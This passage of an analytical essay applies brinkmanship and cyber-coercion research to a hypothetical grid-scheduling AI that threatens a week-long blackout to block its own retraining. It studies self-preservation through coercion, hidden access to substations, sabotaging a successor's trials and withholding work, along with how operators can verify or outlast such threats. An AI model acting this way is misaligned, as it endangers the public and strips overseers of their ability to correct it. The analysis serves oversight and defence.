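A highly capable AI can't easily claim that it might lose control of events. If it can predict every fault and restore the spare capacity in time, a blackout will happen only if it decides to allow one. The situation is then the two-step game again, in which the AI would decide not to.

The AI can control itself fully without fully controlling the grid. A large power station may take hours to start, whereas a fault can spread through a network within minutes, as it did in the final stage of the 2003 blackout. Even a perfect scheduler couldn't restore the missing capacity in time after lightning struck. The operator can look for signs that the AI has more control than it admits. If spare capacity reappears whenever a storm is forecast, the AI is managing the danger, and the daily risk is lower than the average fault record suggests.

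Human leaders can claim more easily than an AI that they might lose self-control. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Pauly and McDermott, 2023) includes failures of self-control as well as accidents among the sources of risk. An AI may not get angry or tired, but Payne's crisis games suggest that its behaviour can still change abruptly, which gives an operator who can't predict it a reason to worry. The AI gains less from saying that it may or may not choose to cause a blackout. Schelling distinguishes uncertainty about events from uncertainty about motives, and thinks that an enemy left guessing only about motives may reasonably suspect a bluff.

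His account of government decisions suggests a more plausible way for AI systems to lose control. Even when leaders are calm, what a government does in a crisis may depend on who is in the room, which studies are finished and who has the authority to act. A subordinate may not make the choice the president would have made. Schwartz and Horowitz note that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated the authority to launch nuclear weapons in some circumstances. Such delegation increases the risk that an officer will act without orders.

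Many loosely coordinated AI agents could create a similar risk. Suppose ten agents run different parts of the grid, and each has a 0.2% chance per day of causing a blackout by making a change without knowing what the others are doing. Together they create a risk of about 2% a day. A single scheduler could also give up some of its control by dividing its work among agents like these.

Agents too loosely coordinated to prevent an accident may also be too loosely coordinated to stand down, which would weaken the AI's threat. If cancelling the retraining has only an even chance of ending the danger, the critical risk doubles to 20%. The operator should then refuse even if it expects the agents to last ten days, because the 18.3% chance of a blackout is below the new threshold. An operator facing many agents should ask whether any of them can make the others stop. If none can, the operator may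 have no reason to give way, even if it has good reason to believe the danger is real.

### Powell's models of brinkmanship

Schelling describes brinkmanship in words and examples. The political scientist Robert Powell turned it into a formal game in 1987. In it, two states in a crisis take turns choosing whether to escalate or back down, and each escalation raises the risk of a disaster neither wants. Neither state knows how much risk the other would accept.

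In models of this kind, a side's resolve is the largest risk of disaster it would accept in order to win. This is different from the grid AI's resolve to carry out a threat after a refusal. The operator's resolve in this sense is the critical risk of 10%. For the AI, winning is worth 10, backing down 0 and a blackout −5, so it would accept a blackout risk of up to 10 ÷ 15, or 67%, if it were certain to win as long as no blackout occurred.

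The AI would accept so much risk because it bears little of the harm. If a blackout were as bad for the AI as for the operator, at −100, it would accept a risk of at most about 9%. At 2% a day, the total risk reaches 9% on the fifth day but takes about 54 days to reach 67%. If nothing in the AI's training makes harm to itself affect its behaviour, the −5 becomes 0 and the AI never has a reason to back down.

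An operator facing an AI with so little to lose should put less effort into outlasting it and more into restoring human control. The operator should also treat the AI's willingness to run the risk as weaker evidence of resolve than a government's willingness to risk war. A government that risks war endangers itself, so its willingness to do so is evidence of how much it cares about the dispute. When a risk falls almost entirely on other people, an AI with only a mild objection to retraining might create it as readily as one with a strong objection.

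An AI willing to accept a 67% risk will not necessarily beat an operator willing to accept only 10%. Powell (1988), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, finds that when neither state is sure of the other's resolve, the more resolute one may lose, and greater resolve can even make a state less likely to win. Powell reports that several earlier analyses of nuclear crises had concluded instead that the more resolute state would prevail.

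In the grid example, the less resolute side can win if the other side overestimates its resolve. Suppose the AI would give up after three days, having accepted a risk of 5.9%. The operator would accept 10%, so it could outlast the AI if it knew this. But if the operator thinks there is an even chance that the AI would last ten days, it should give way at once, because the 50% chance that the AI gives up sooner is below the 56% needed to make waiting worthwhile.

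The earlier bluffing game illustrates how AIs can get their way less often when they care more about avoiding retraining. With 10 to gain and 40 to lose, a bluffer broke even when the operator gave way 80% of the time. If all bluffers stood to gain 40 instead, and the operator knew this, it would have to cut that rate to 50% to keep them from bluffing more often. This result depends on the operator adjusting its policy over many threats, so it is less relevant to a utility that has just received its first threat.

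Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, lets a state choose how much military power to use, a choice that the standard accounts leave out. Using more power improves the state's chance of winning but also raises the risk of nuclear war. In his model, the more likely it is that the defender has greater resolve, the less power the challenger uses. If the grid AI behaved this way, a mild opening move, such as removing only a little spare capacity, could mean that it expected a determined operator. The operator shouldn't take it as proof that the AI had nothing stronger available.

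The operator's own preparations can also either reduce the danger or add to it. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance*, a 2025 article in the journal *International Organization*, models conventional wars that may turn nuclear by accident. It finds that this risk may either raise or lower the amount a state must spend on conventional forces to deter an attack. On the grid, sending engineers to run substations by hand reduces the AI's control. But it also puts more people on a network with no spare capacity, where a mistake could start the blackout they are trying to prevent.

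### The Cuban missile crisis

The best-known test of Schelling's theory took place two years after he published it. On 22 October 1962 President Kennedy announced a naval blockade to stop more Soviet weapons from reaching Cuba. The blockade couldn't remove the missiles already there, and it did little direct harm to the Soviet Union. But it brought the two countries' ships close together while their nuclear forces were on alert, which made an unintended war more likely.

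On 27 October, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's permission, killing its pilot. The same day, American sailors dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine to force it to surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed the next day to withdraw the missiles.

Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen later wrote that the president had put the odds of war between one in three and even. If the risk had been the same on each of the crisis's thirteen days, the daily risk would have been about 3% to 5%, somewhat higher than the grid AI's 2%. But the danger was probably concentrated in a few days.

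Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) model the Cuban missile crisis as a case of brinkmanship, and their estimates suggest that it came very close to war. They argue that a sensible strategist makes the smallest threat that will work, because threats can fail and the threatened disaster can happen by accident. Without those risks, there would be no reason to limit a threat's size, since a successful threat is never carried out. A blockade is closer to the smallest workable threat than an ultimatum promising nuclear war.

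The events fit Schelling's theory fairly well. The danger was real, both leaders could see much of it, officers far from Washington and Moscow could make it worse, and withdrawing the missiles would greatly reduce it. But the submarine's torpedo shows the limits of deliberate risk-taking. The Americans didn't know about it, so it couldn't influence their decisions, yet it could have started a nuclear war. If the grid AI had misunderstood how one of the protective relays worked, the true risk could likewise be far higher than the AI or the operator thought.

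Other explanations of the outcome are plausible. Kennedy secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey, so Khrushchev received something in return. Both leaders also tried to reduce the danger when it became acute, and Kennedy decided not to retaliate for the lost plane. This looks more like two frightened governments making a deal than one outlasting the other. The same fear may have pushed both towards the deal.

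American strength near Cuba may also have mattered. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a state can coerce a nuclear-armed opponent by threatening to win a limited success with conventional forces. The state needs, among other things, a military option that would work without escalating further than it wants. The United States had assembled a large force for air strikes and an invasion, although nobody could be confident that an attack would stay limited. If this force persuaded Khrushchev, the risk of losing control mattered less than what the Americans could do deliberately.

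The grid operator should consider the small harms that the AI can inflict reliably as well as the large one it mentions. For example, the AI might be able to cut power to one district for an hour each day without endangering the rest of the region. If each cut caused the operator a loss of 2, five days of cuts would be as bad as cancelling the retraining. The expected daily loss is the same as from a 2% chance of losing 100, but the AI wouldn't need to persuade anyone that it might lose control.

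A single crisis can't show which explanation is right. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) lists the difficulties of using such crises as evidence, including choosing cases and working out what would otherwise have happened. A government that expects to lose a crisis may also avoid starting one, so the crises that did take place are an unrepresentative sample of the disputes in which a threat might have worked. The peaceful ending of the Cuban crisis doesn't show that the risk was small, because a crisis with a high risk of war can still end peacefully.

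### The dispute over nuclear coercion

Researchers have tried to overcome these problems by comparing many cases. The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann doubt that nuclear weapons are much use for anything except self-defence. Their 2013 article *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* examined more than 200 military threats made between 1918 and 2001 to compel another state to do something. Threats by nuclear-armed states were no more likely to succeed than those by other states.

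*Standoffs*, a chapter of Sechser and Fuhrmann's 2017 book, gives part of the explanation. A target gives way when it expects either to lose by force or to suffer more than victory is worth. Nuclear weapons have limited use for conquering territory, and Sechser and Fuhrmann also think that threats to punish with them are hard to believe. As Schwartz and Horowitz summarise the argument, using nuclear weapons against a nuclear-armed rival invites devastating retaliation, and even against a state without nuclear weapons, the attacker could face sanctions, isolation and a hostile alliance.

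Matthew Kroenig, also a political scientist, thinks nuclear weapons can be effective tools of coercion. His 2013 article *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* examined 52 pairings of nuclear-armed states in crises and found that the state with more nuclear weapons was more likely to prevail. He argues that such a state would suffer less in a nuclear war and can therefore run a greater risk of one.

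The two findings conflict less than they seem, because the studies made different comparisons. Sechser and Fuhrmann asked whether having nuclear weapons helps a state compel others. Kroenig looked only at crises between nuclear-armed states and asked whether having more weapons than the opponent helped. Nuclear weapons could add little to most threats and still give the better-armed side an advantage when two nuclear-armed states are each waiting for the other to back down. But a country with more nuclear weapons may also have a stronger army or more allies, so the number of weapons may not have decided the crises Kroenig studied. Schwartz and Horowitz caution that case studies and historical statistics of this kind often can't separate cause from coincidence.

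If Kroenig is right about the mechanism, the grid AI has the advantage because it would suffer far less from a blackout than the operator would. The main objection to applying the mechanism, which comes from Powell, is that the AI's ability to tolerate risk helps only if it changes what the operator expects. An operator that doesn't know how little the AI has to lose may try to outwait it.

Sechser and Fuhrmann's reasons for doubt apply best to an AI that threatens to cause a blackout deliberately. They argue that carrying out a nuclear threat would usually hurt the threatener too much, and the same is true of the AI in the two-step game. This objection is weaker when the risk already exists, because the operator doesn't have to believe that the AI would later choose a disaster. Even then, their historical evidence gives the operator some reason to expect that the AI might fail to get its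 way, since a government can doubt that a crisis will get out of control just as it can doubt a direct threat.

Their scepticism is also weakest when a state is defending its own territory against attack. If the grid AI behaves as though retraining would destroy it, its position is closer to self-defence than to blackmail for gain. But if it then demands fewer logs or more control over power stations, it is using the same danger to obtain something new, and the operator has more reason to doubt that it would hold out as long.

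## Whether an AI can prove its capability without spending it

When the grid AI runs the network short of spare capacity, engineers can check the danger by reading the schedules, but they can't check a hidden route into the grid's equipment that way. Suppose the AI claims that it has secretly gained control of several substations and could use them to cause the week-long blackout. As with a hidden trigger, the operator has little reason to believe the claim without details, but enough detail to be convincing would let the engineers close the route. Proving the capability therefore tends to remove the AI's leverage, which lasts only while the operator believes in the capability and the AI can still use it.

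### Why hidden access makes a poor threat

Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, call the difficulty of proving a cyber capability without losing it the cyber commitment problem, and they contrast cyber operations with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union could parade its missiles through Red Square and let satellites photograph its submarine bases, because knowing about the missiles didn't enable anyone to stop them all. A cyber operation works only while the victim doesn't know about it. Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but engineers patched the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery. A secret software flaw can sell for hundreds of thousands of dollars but loses almost all that value once it becomes public.

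Gartzke and Lindsay conclude that cyber operations are much more useful for winning a fight than for warning an opponent. If a threat is detailed enough to convince the target, the target also learns what to repair, but if it is vague, the target can't distinguish it from a bluff. Vagueness can still help a bluffer a little, because the target may mistake the bluffer for someone who has the means to carry out the threat.

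Even a threatener that wants to be honest can weaken its threat by revealing what it can do. Japan couldn't warn the United States in 1941 of what it could do at Pearl Harbor, because the Americans would have dispersed their fleet and spoiled the attack. Similarly, a grid AI that really has the access it claims could make itself believed, unlike the states in Fearon's theory, but it would lose its bargaining position by doing so.

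Gartzke and Lindsay worry most about a secret attack on the systems that control nuclear weapons, because the victim may keep relying on a deterrent that no longer works. The operator similarly relies on human schedulers and on crews who can run substations by hand. An AI that had secretly disabled the manual controls couldn't reveal this without prompting a repair, and if it stayed silent, the operator would refuse its demand with misplaced confidence. The operator should therefore have its own staff test those controls before it refuses.

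There are exceptions. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, works when paying is cheaper than investigating or reinstalling the system. Some access also takes so long to remove that an attacker can reveal it and still use it. If the operator needed three weeks to replace the affected equipment, the AI could prove its access and keep it for those three weeks. But the operator could then postpone the retraining until the new equipment was in place. In the earlier example, the operator loses only 1 from a month's delay, compared with 10 from cancelling. Slow repairs would therefore get the AI a delay. To get the retraining cancelled, it would have to find new access as fast as the engineers removed the old.

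### When states reveal their secrets

Governments sometimes reveal secret capabilities on purpose. Green and Long (2017) suggest in *Invisible Doomsday Machines* that the decision should depend on how unique the capability is and how well the adversary could counter it.

They illustrate this with two American programmes from the early 1980s. According to East German intelligence sources, one called CANOPY WING was meant to disrupt Soviet military command systems. The United States kept it secret because the Soviet Union could have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily. But in 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air defence radio conversations to show that Moscow was lying about the incident. The ability to intercept them was useful but hardly unique. Changing the procedures and encryption would also have been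 expensive for the Soviet Union, and its air defence forces were likely to resist a major overhaul.

In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long (2020) develop the argument as it applies to long peacetime rivalries. They find that states are more likely to reveal a capability when they could duplicate it and when they doubt that the adversary can counter it. Most earlier research had emphasised how little reason states have to reveal such capabilities. The article's main evidence is the Cold War contest over missile submarines, which also shows the harm disclosure can do. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet submarines and kept this secret. A spy ring gave the secret away, and the United States needed years to recover part of the ability.

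Both conditions could hold on a power grid. A general-purpose model that can find new weaknesses quickly could replace one it gave up, and a utility may be slow to change equipment it can't easily take out of service. But the operator has a countermeasure that the Soviet Union lacked. It can disconnect the AI from the network without first finding every weakness. After that, the AI could use only what it had already left on other machines.

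The argument also applies less well to an AI that expects retraining next week. A state in a long rivalry can give up a secret now to gain respect for years, but such an AI has almost no later disputes in which to benefit. Jensen, in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, identifies three reasons states may reveal secrets during a crisis: to substitute for direct military action, to reduce the risk in a contest of brinkmanship, or to make up for weakness on the battlefield. The last reason should make the operator cautious about treating disclosure as a sign of strength, since an AI might disclose a secret because its other means of pressure aren't working.

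Holmes (2020), reviewing the 2020 article in *Article Review 145*, objects that a state needn't choose between concealing and revealing a capability. It can show that its missile can sink ships at a certain distance but hide the technical data an enemy would need to defend against it. Green and Long had made a similar suggestion in 2017. They report that in the 1980s the United States apparently let the Soviet Union learn that American stealth aircraft were hard to detect, while feeding it false information about how they worked. A CIA assessment in 1988 found no evidence that the Soviet Union had built a system to counter them.

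This would be harder for the grid AI. It would be acting on the operator's own machines, so a demonstration would usually leave records that help engineers find the cause. Holmes also points out that a weapon nobody has practised with may perform badly or fail. An AI that has kept its access completely secret may never have tested it on live equipment.

Holmes also gives a reason to distrust impressive displays. Soviet warships looked more formidable than American ones because they carried their missiles, guns and antennae on deck, but the American ships, which kept their missiles inside the hull, were better. On the grid, an AI that set off hundreds of alarms at once would worry control-room operators more than one that quietly controlled a few relays, though control of the relays might matter far more.

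The other published exchange about the article, Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence*, concerns technological diffusion, the spread of a technology to new users. Foreign hackers could exploit a grid weakness that the AI disclosed if the details leaked before the utility fixed it. The operator should therefore keep the disclosure confidential but promptly share it with other utilities that use the same equipment.

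An AI might also do better by never making a threat. *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions* (Vićić, Davis and Mehta, 2025) models sabotage that makes a government doubt its own competence. Before Iran discovered Stuxnet, more than 20% of the centrifuges at its Natanz plant may have been failing, compared with a normal rate of perhaps up to 10%. Officials couldn't find the cause and fired scientists. In the model, a government that loses faith in a project and is also under sanctions for it may give it up without knowing anyone sabotaged it.

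The grid AI could similarly make trial runs of its retrained successor look unreliable, so that the operator chose to drop the retraining. Vićić and colleagues find that this kind of sabotage quickly loses its effect as the target grows more confident that the attacker can carry it out. An open threat would therefore undermine the hidden sabotage, because the operator would suspect the AI whenever a trial went badly. People who don't depend on the AI for data should judge those trials, whether or not it has made a threat.

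### A small demonstration

The most direct proof would be a small version of the threatened harm. The AI could announce that a certain substation will disconnect at three o'clock and reconnect ten minutes later. If this happens, the AI has shown that it can affect real equipment at a time it chooses, while the operator is watching.

The operator should first ask whether the AI already had permission to take the demonstrated action. The AI starts and stops power stations every day, so stopping one at three o'clock proves nothing new, but disconnecting a substation it has no authority over proves it has access it shouldn't have.

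Even then, a ten-minute demonstration at one substation is much smaller than a week-long blackout. It isn't evidence that the AI could overcome the protective relays in many places, damage equipment or obstruct repairs. Repeating the demonstration at six substations on the same afternoon would reduce the doubt about scale, but it would also give the engineers six sets of records to study.

A demonstration on live equipment also shows that the AI is willing to break rules and inconvenience people. The operator should therefore raise its estimate of the AI's willingness to carry out the threat, but only slightly, because an AI that would cut off a few streets for ten minutes may be very unlikely to cut off a region for a week. Payne's models behaved differently over small and large matters, though they showed less restraint over the large ones.

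### Disclosing one weakness out of many

In *Swaggering in Cyberspace* (2016), Neuman and Poznansky propose a way for states to make cyber threats believable. A state that knows of many secret weaknesses in its target's systems privately tells the target about one of them, without exploiting it. The target can repair that weakness but has to assume there are others.

They give three reasons why this might work. First, a state would be unlikely to give up its best weapon, so the disclosure suggests that it has better ones left. Second, the state gives up the use of a weakness that took time and skill to find. Third, the choice of weakness shows how much the state cares about the dispute, since a flaw that could cut off a region's water is a larger sacrifice than one that could block access to a database. A private disclosure also lets the target give way without public embarrassment.

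Suppose the grid AI has ten independent means of access to equipment and needs any six of them to cause the week-long blackout. It discloses one, and the engineers close it and search for the rest. If each of the other nine has an 80% chance of surviving the search, the AI has a 91% chance of keeping at least six. If each has a 50% chance, the AI's chance of keeping at least six falls to 25%.

| Chance that each means survives the search | AI disclosed none, ten left | AI disclosed one, nine left | AI disclosed four, six left |
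|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Over 99% | 99% | 53% |
| 80% | 97% | 91% | 26% |
| 70% | 85% | 73% | 12% |
| 60% | 63% | 48% | 5% |
| 50% | 38% | 25% | 2% |

The search weakens the AI more than the disclosure does. At 50%, a search alone would leave the AI with enough access 38% of the time, and disclosing one weakness beforehand lowers this only to 25%. So an AI that expects a search regardless loses little by disclosing one weakness. The operator has the same reason to search whether or not the AI discloses anything.

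These figures assume that the search finds or misses each means independently. Neuman and Poznansky warn that disclosing one weakness may expose others that rely on the same way in. If all nine means depended on one component, the AI would keep all of them or none, so its chance of having enough access would be 80% in the 80% case and 50% in the 50% case. Compared with independent means, this leaves the AI worse off if the search is weak but better off if it is thorough. If the disclosed means also depends on that component, however, disclosing it leads the engineers to the component, and the AI may lose all nine.

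Disclosure is also less useful as a costly signal than Neuman and Poznansky suggest, at least in this case. An AI with ten means of attack lowers its chance of success when it discloses one. An AI with only three can't cause the blackout anyway, so it loses nothing. For a costly signal to work, a bluffer should lose more by sending it, but here the AI that can carry out its threat loses more. A state would lose something by disclosing even a single weakness, because it could have used that weakness for spying or a smaller attack.

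Disclosure at least rules out AIs that have found nothing. Of the 1,000 AIs in the earlier example, 200 can cause the blackout. Suppose each of those has ten means of access, another 100 have three each, and the remaining 700 have none. If every AI that has a means of access discloses one, 300 do so, and 200 of them can carry out the threat. The operator's estimate of the chance that the AI is capable rises from 20% to 67%. If the chance that it is willing is still 10%, the chance of a deliberate blackout is 6.7%, below the critical risk of 10%.

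If half the means survive a search, only 51 of the 200 would still have enough. The estimate of capability is then 17%, and the chance of a deliberate blackout is 1.7%, slightly lower than before the AI disclosed anything. An operator with good engineers can therefore gain from receiving the proof.

### Sealed predictions

The AI could keep its method secret by committing to a prediction that it reveals later. Computer scientists do this with a hash, a short string of characters calculated from a longer text. Nobody can feasibly work back from a good hash to an unpredictable text, or find a second text with the same hash. If the AI publishes the hash before the predicted event and the text afterwards, the operator can check that the AI wrote the text before the event.

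Anthropic keeps a public ledger of this kind for software flaws. Until the software's maintainers hear about a flaw, its entry contains only a date and a hash of the finding's details. Anthropic adds more information as disclosure proceeds. The dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared, so an outsider can rely only on the day they saw the hash. The grid operator should likewise record when it received a sealed message, on a machine that the AI can't alter.

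Suppose the AI makes a sealed prediction that a particular transformer will trip on Thursday, and the transformer trips. The operator knows the AI expected the event, but not that the AI caused it. An AI that monitors maintenance data could have predicted the fault from rising temperatures. The prediction is stronger evidence of control if it concerns something nobody could otherwise forecast, such as the exact second a healthy breaker opens.

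The AI might also seal many predictions and open only the ones that come true. If it seals 20, each with a 5% chance of being right by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be right. The operator should therefore ask how many predictions the AI has sealed, and count any it refuses to open as failures.

Sealing could improve the disclosure in the previous example. Suppose the AI seals descriptions of all ten means of access, and the operator picks at random which ones it must open. An AI with only three real means would have to invent seven, so it would pass one check 30% of the time and two checks about 7% of the time. If the AI passed two checks, the operator would be about 97% sure that it had been able to cause the blackout.

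The AI would have only eight means left. If each had an 80% chance of surviving a search, the AI would have about an 80% chance of keeping at least six. Even without a search, the chance of a deliberate blackout would be 9.7%, just below the critical risk, because only one in ten AIs able to cause a blackout is willing to do so. The search reduces that chance to about 7.7%, so the operator should still refuse.

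Letting the operator choose which descriptions to open matters because an AI that chose for itself would open the real ones and keep the invented ones sealed. Anthropic couldn't give details of over 99% of the flaws that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found, because nobody had patched them yet, so readers had to judge the whole set from the less than 1% it could discuss. But those examples depended on which flaws had been fixed, which is less suspicious than a threatener picking its best ones.

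### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In a common illustration, you have a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and you want to prove to a friend who can't tell red from green that the colours differ. The friend shows you a ball in each hand, puts them behind their back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. You then say whether they were swapped. If the balls were the same colour, you could only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the friend is convinced that the colours differ but still doesn't know which ball is red.

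Researchers have applied the idea to software flaws. DARPA (2021), the American defence research agency, described how someone who finds a flaw could convince the software's maker that it exists without revealing so much that they lose their chance of a reward. Until then, much research had focused on making proofs quick to send and check. DARPA's programme was intended for much more complicated statements, the kind a defence department might need to prove.

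One result was Cheesecloth, a tool that lets an analyst prove that a program contains a flaw without showing where the flaw is or how to exploit it, according to Galois' *Introducing Cheesecloth*. The analyst and the software maker first agree on a program and on what counts as a violation, such as the program reading data it shouldn't. The analyst then proves that they know an input that causes the violation, without revealing the input.

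Google used such a proof in March 2026 to support a claim about a future attack. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, announced that a quantum computer could break the cryptography that protects many cryptocurrencies with about a twentieth of the hardware previously thought necessary. They kept the design of the calculation secret, but proved that Google had a design for the central step that stayed within stated resource limits and gave the correct result on 9,024 randomly chosen inputs in a simulator.

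The secret lasted about two months. Craig Gidney, who had found the improved method, reports in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that a French researcher, André Schrottenloher, had matched the result by combining ideas from papers that Gidney's group had already published. Gidney had expected something like this. Announcing that a secret solution exists attracts people to the problem, and knowing that it can be solved can make a solution easier to find. People also learn from the proof who has the secret and could be forced to reveal it.

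All three of Gidney's reasons would make it hard for the grid AI to protect its access with a zero-knowledge proof. The proof would reveal less than full disclosure, but the AI's engineers would still learn that a flaw existed and, because the proof has to name the program, which program to search. They could also try to extract the secret by studying the AI's logs and a copy of the AI, a much gentler method than the one Gidney had in mind.

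The program that checks a proof can itself be faulty. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security company Trail of Bits forged a proof with better figures than Google's. Google's checking program accepted the forged proof until Google corrected the program. The forgery did not affect Google's scientific claim. The operator should have someone other than the AI write and test the checking program, since an AI that can break into a substation might also be able to forge a proof.

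Even a sound proof about grid software would establish very little about whether an AI could cause a blackout. The kind of proof Cheesecloth produces applies to a fixed copy of a program. It can't show that the substations run that exact version with the same settings, that the AI can get its input to them, or that the software will be unchanged next week. It also doesn't cover the protective relays, transformers and repair crews, which are outside the program.

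The AI could try to prove something about the operator's own simulator, for instance that it knows instructions that would leave the simulated region without power for a week. This is close to what Google did with its simulated calculations. The result would be only as good as the simulator. Engineers build grid simulators to study faults and power flows, so they may model a crew's response to an attack badly or leave it out. The proof also couldn't show that the AI would give those instructions after a refusal, because it would be about software and not the AI's willingness to act.

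### Withholding work

All these difficulties come from secrecy, but an AI could apply pressure without any secret by stopping its work instead of sabotaging equipment. The operator already knows which decisions the AI makes and roughly what would happen if nobody made them. Stopping for an hour would show how much the operator depends on the AI, without helping the engineers prevent it from stopping again.

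The Ulster Workers' Council, a group of Protestant trade unionists, used this kind of leverage in Northern Ireland in May 1974. It opposed the new government, in which unionists and nationalists shared power, and a planned Council of Ireland that would link that government with Dublin. On 14 May it called a general strike and demanded new elections. Support was patchy on the first full day, but striking workers at Ballylumford, the region's largest power station, reduced the electricity supply in stages. The power cuts closed factories, including many whose staff had turned up for work.

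The British government could negotiate with the strikers, take over the power stations or let the power-sharing government fall. Merlyn Rees, the minister responsible for Northern Ireland, declared a state of emergency on 19 May but refused to negotiate. The army had too few specialists to run the stations without the stations' engineers, and it couldn't count on them to stay if soldiers moved in. On 27 May soldiers took control of petrol supplies instead. The council responded by threatening to withdraw from essential services and run down the electricity supply completely. The next day Brian Faulkner, the head of the power-sharing government, resigned, and the strike ended soon afterwards.

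The power workers didn't need to prove a hidden capability, because everyone knew they ran Ballylumford. Each reduction in supply showed their strength without giving the government a way to prevent the next one. Cutting power in stages also let them threaten further cuts. A complete shutdown on the first day would have harmed the strikers' own supporters as much as anyone and left the council with little more to threaten.

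Control of the electricity supply wasn't the only reason the strike succeeded. Loyalist paramilitaries blocked roads and intimidated people who wanted to work. The power-sharing government was already weak, and candidates opposed to the agreement had won 11 of Northern Ireland's 12 seats in the British parliament that February. The strike is good evidence that showing this kind of leverage doesn't use it up, but weaker evidence of how much control of electricity could have achieved alone.

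If the grid AI withheld its work, it would have leverage only until someone could replace it. Suppose the operator loses 3 for each day without the AI, and human schedulers need four days to take over. The operator would then lose 12 from a refusal, slightly more than the 10 it loses by cancelling the retraining. If the schedulers practised until they could take over in two days, it would lose only 6. In 1974 the government couldn't train a new workforce for Ballylumford within two weeks. An operator that starts training its own staff when it installs the AI may never be in that position.

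Two other differences favour the operator. It may be able to start an earlier copy of the AI or an older scheduling program, whereas nobody could copy the power workers. The AI is also objecting to retraining, which may take it out of service anyway. If the operator has already arranged for people to schedule the grid during that time, a strike would cause no disruption it hadn't prepared for. The AI would gain from stopping work mainly if the operator planned to retrain a copy while the original kept running.

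Withholding work is also less likely to cause the week-long blackout described in the AI's message. If the AI stops scheduling power stations, they won't all shut down, and the control room can keep using yesterday's plan for a while at some extra expense. An operator that confirms it depends heavily on the AI has learned that it could face a costly strike, but it doesn't have proof that the AI could carry out a much larger act of sabotage.

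### What the operator should ask for

The operator can ask for proof without agreeing to anything in return. The operator should start with the hardest part of the threat to carry out, keeping the power off for a week. The AI could explain which equipment would be out of action and why crews couldn't repair or bypass it sooner, without saying how it would get access. Engineers who don't rely on the AI's data can then check whether the explanation makes sense. If the explanation accounts for only a few hours without power, the critical risk rises.

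To check a claim of access, the operator could ask the AI for sealed descriptions and choose which ones it must open. The operator could also ask the AI to affect spare equipment that isn't connected to any customers. Either way, the operator should set the time and the target, and record the result on separate instruments. The operator should refuse any extra permissions the AI says it needs for the demonstration, since those could create the capability the AI is trying to prove.

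The same requests help distinguish a threat from a warning, because an AI that wanted to prevent a blackout would have no reason to withhold the details.

A refusal is much weaker evidence about whether a threat is a bluff. Suppose the operator asks all 1,000 AIs for proof of access. Because proof would help the engineers, only 60 of the 200 AIs that can cause the blackout provide it. Another 40, from the 800 that can't, offer something that looks convincing. Of the 900 that refuse, 140 are able to cause the blackout, or about 16%, compared with an estimate of 20% before the request. The chance of a deliberate blackout therefore falls only from 2% to 1.6%.

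If an AI lost nothing by proving its capability, and 180 of the 200 able AIs therefore did so, only 20 of the 780 that refused would be able to carry out the threat. The chance of a deliberate blackout after a refusal would then fall to about 0.3%. The operator can't easily remove the AI's risk by promising to leave its access alone, because the operator's duty to its customers would require it to break that promise. The operator should keep searching for hidden access after a refusal, because an AI that had such access would also have good reason to say nothing more.

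## Testing the threat with partial shutdowns

If the AI refuses to prove that it can black out the region, the operator can switch off part of the AI and see what happens. The operator might give human schedulers control of a few power stations for a day, or block only the AI's maintenance orders. Before trying this, the operator needs to know how much a partial shutdown would reveal and how likely it is to provoke the blackout.

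### Probes and salami tactics

Governments have long tested each other's threats with small steps. In *Deterrence in American Foreign Policy* (1974), the political scientists Alexander George and Richard Smoke describe the limited probe, in which a government that doubts an opponent's commitment takes a small action it can easily reverse or enlarge. The opponent's response helps it decide what to do next. Schelling notes in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, that the government can disown the action. It stops a convoy or flies over a border, then blames an accident or a disobedient officer if it meets resistance, or repeats the action on a larger scale if it doesn't.

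Salami tactics use such steps to gain ground as well as information. Maass (2021), in *Salami Tactics*, traces the name back to at least the late 1940s, when the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi claimed to have beaten his rivals by inciting them to abandon larger and larger parts of their own party. The lecture *Credible Commitments* describes how the Soviet Union could take West Berlin through a series of steps, each with an excuse and none clearly an invasion. The Soviets would send a division to calm some border clashes, then close the corridor to the city, then have the East Germans offer to supply the people cut off.

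The grid operator is well placed to use these tactics because its AI has threatened only one very large punishment. If the operator moves one power station a day to human control, a week-long blackout may never look like a fitting response.

The AI could solve this problem by dividing its threat too. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling suggests that someone who wants to stop a man from kicking a dog should threaten him with a modest punishment for each step he takes towards it. The grid AI could threaten an hour's outage for each station it loses. Threats of small punishments are easier to believe, and carrying out the first few makes the rest more credible. An operator should therefore expect a reaction to small tests if its AI has made a graduated threat, but not if the AI has threatened only the week-long blackout.

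According to Maass, the conditions that make salami tactics attractive include damaging retaliation, little chance of the other side reversing the steps, steps that are easy to take, and a way to calm the other side's fears about what comes next. The operator's situation meets most of these conditions. A blackout would harm everyone, the operator owns the controls, and the AI can't easily take back a station that people are running by hand. But the operator can't easily calm the AI's fears, because the AI knows that the steps lead to retraining.

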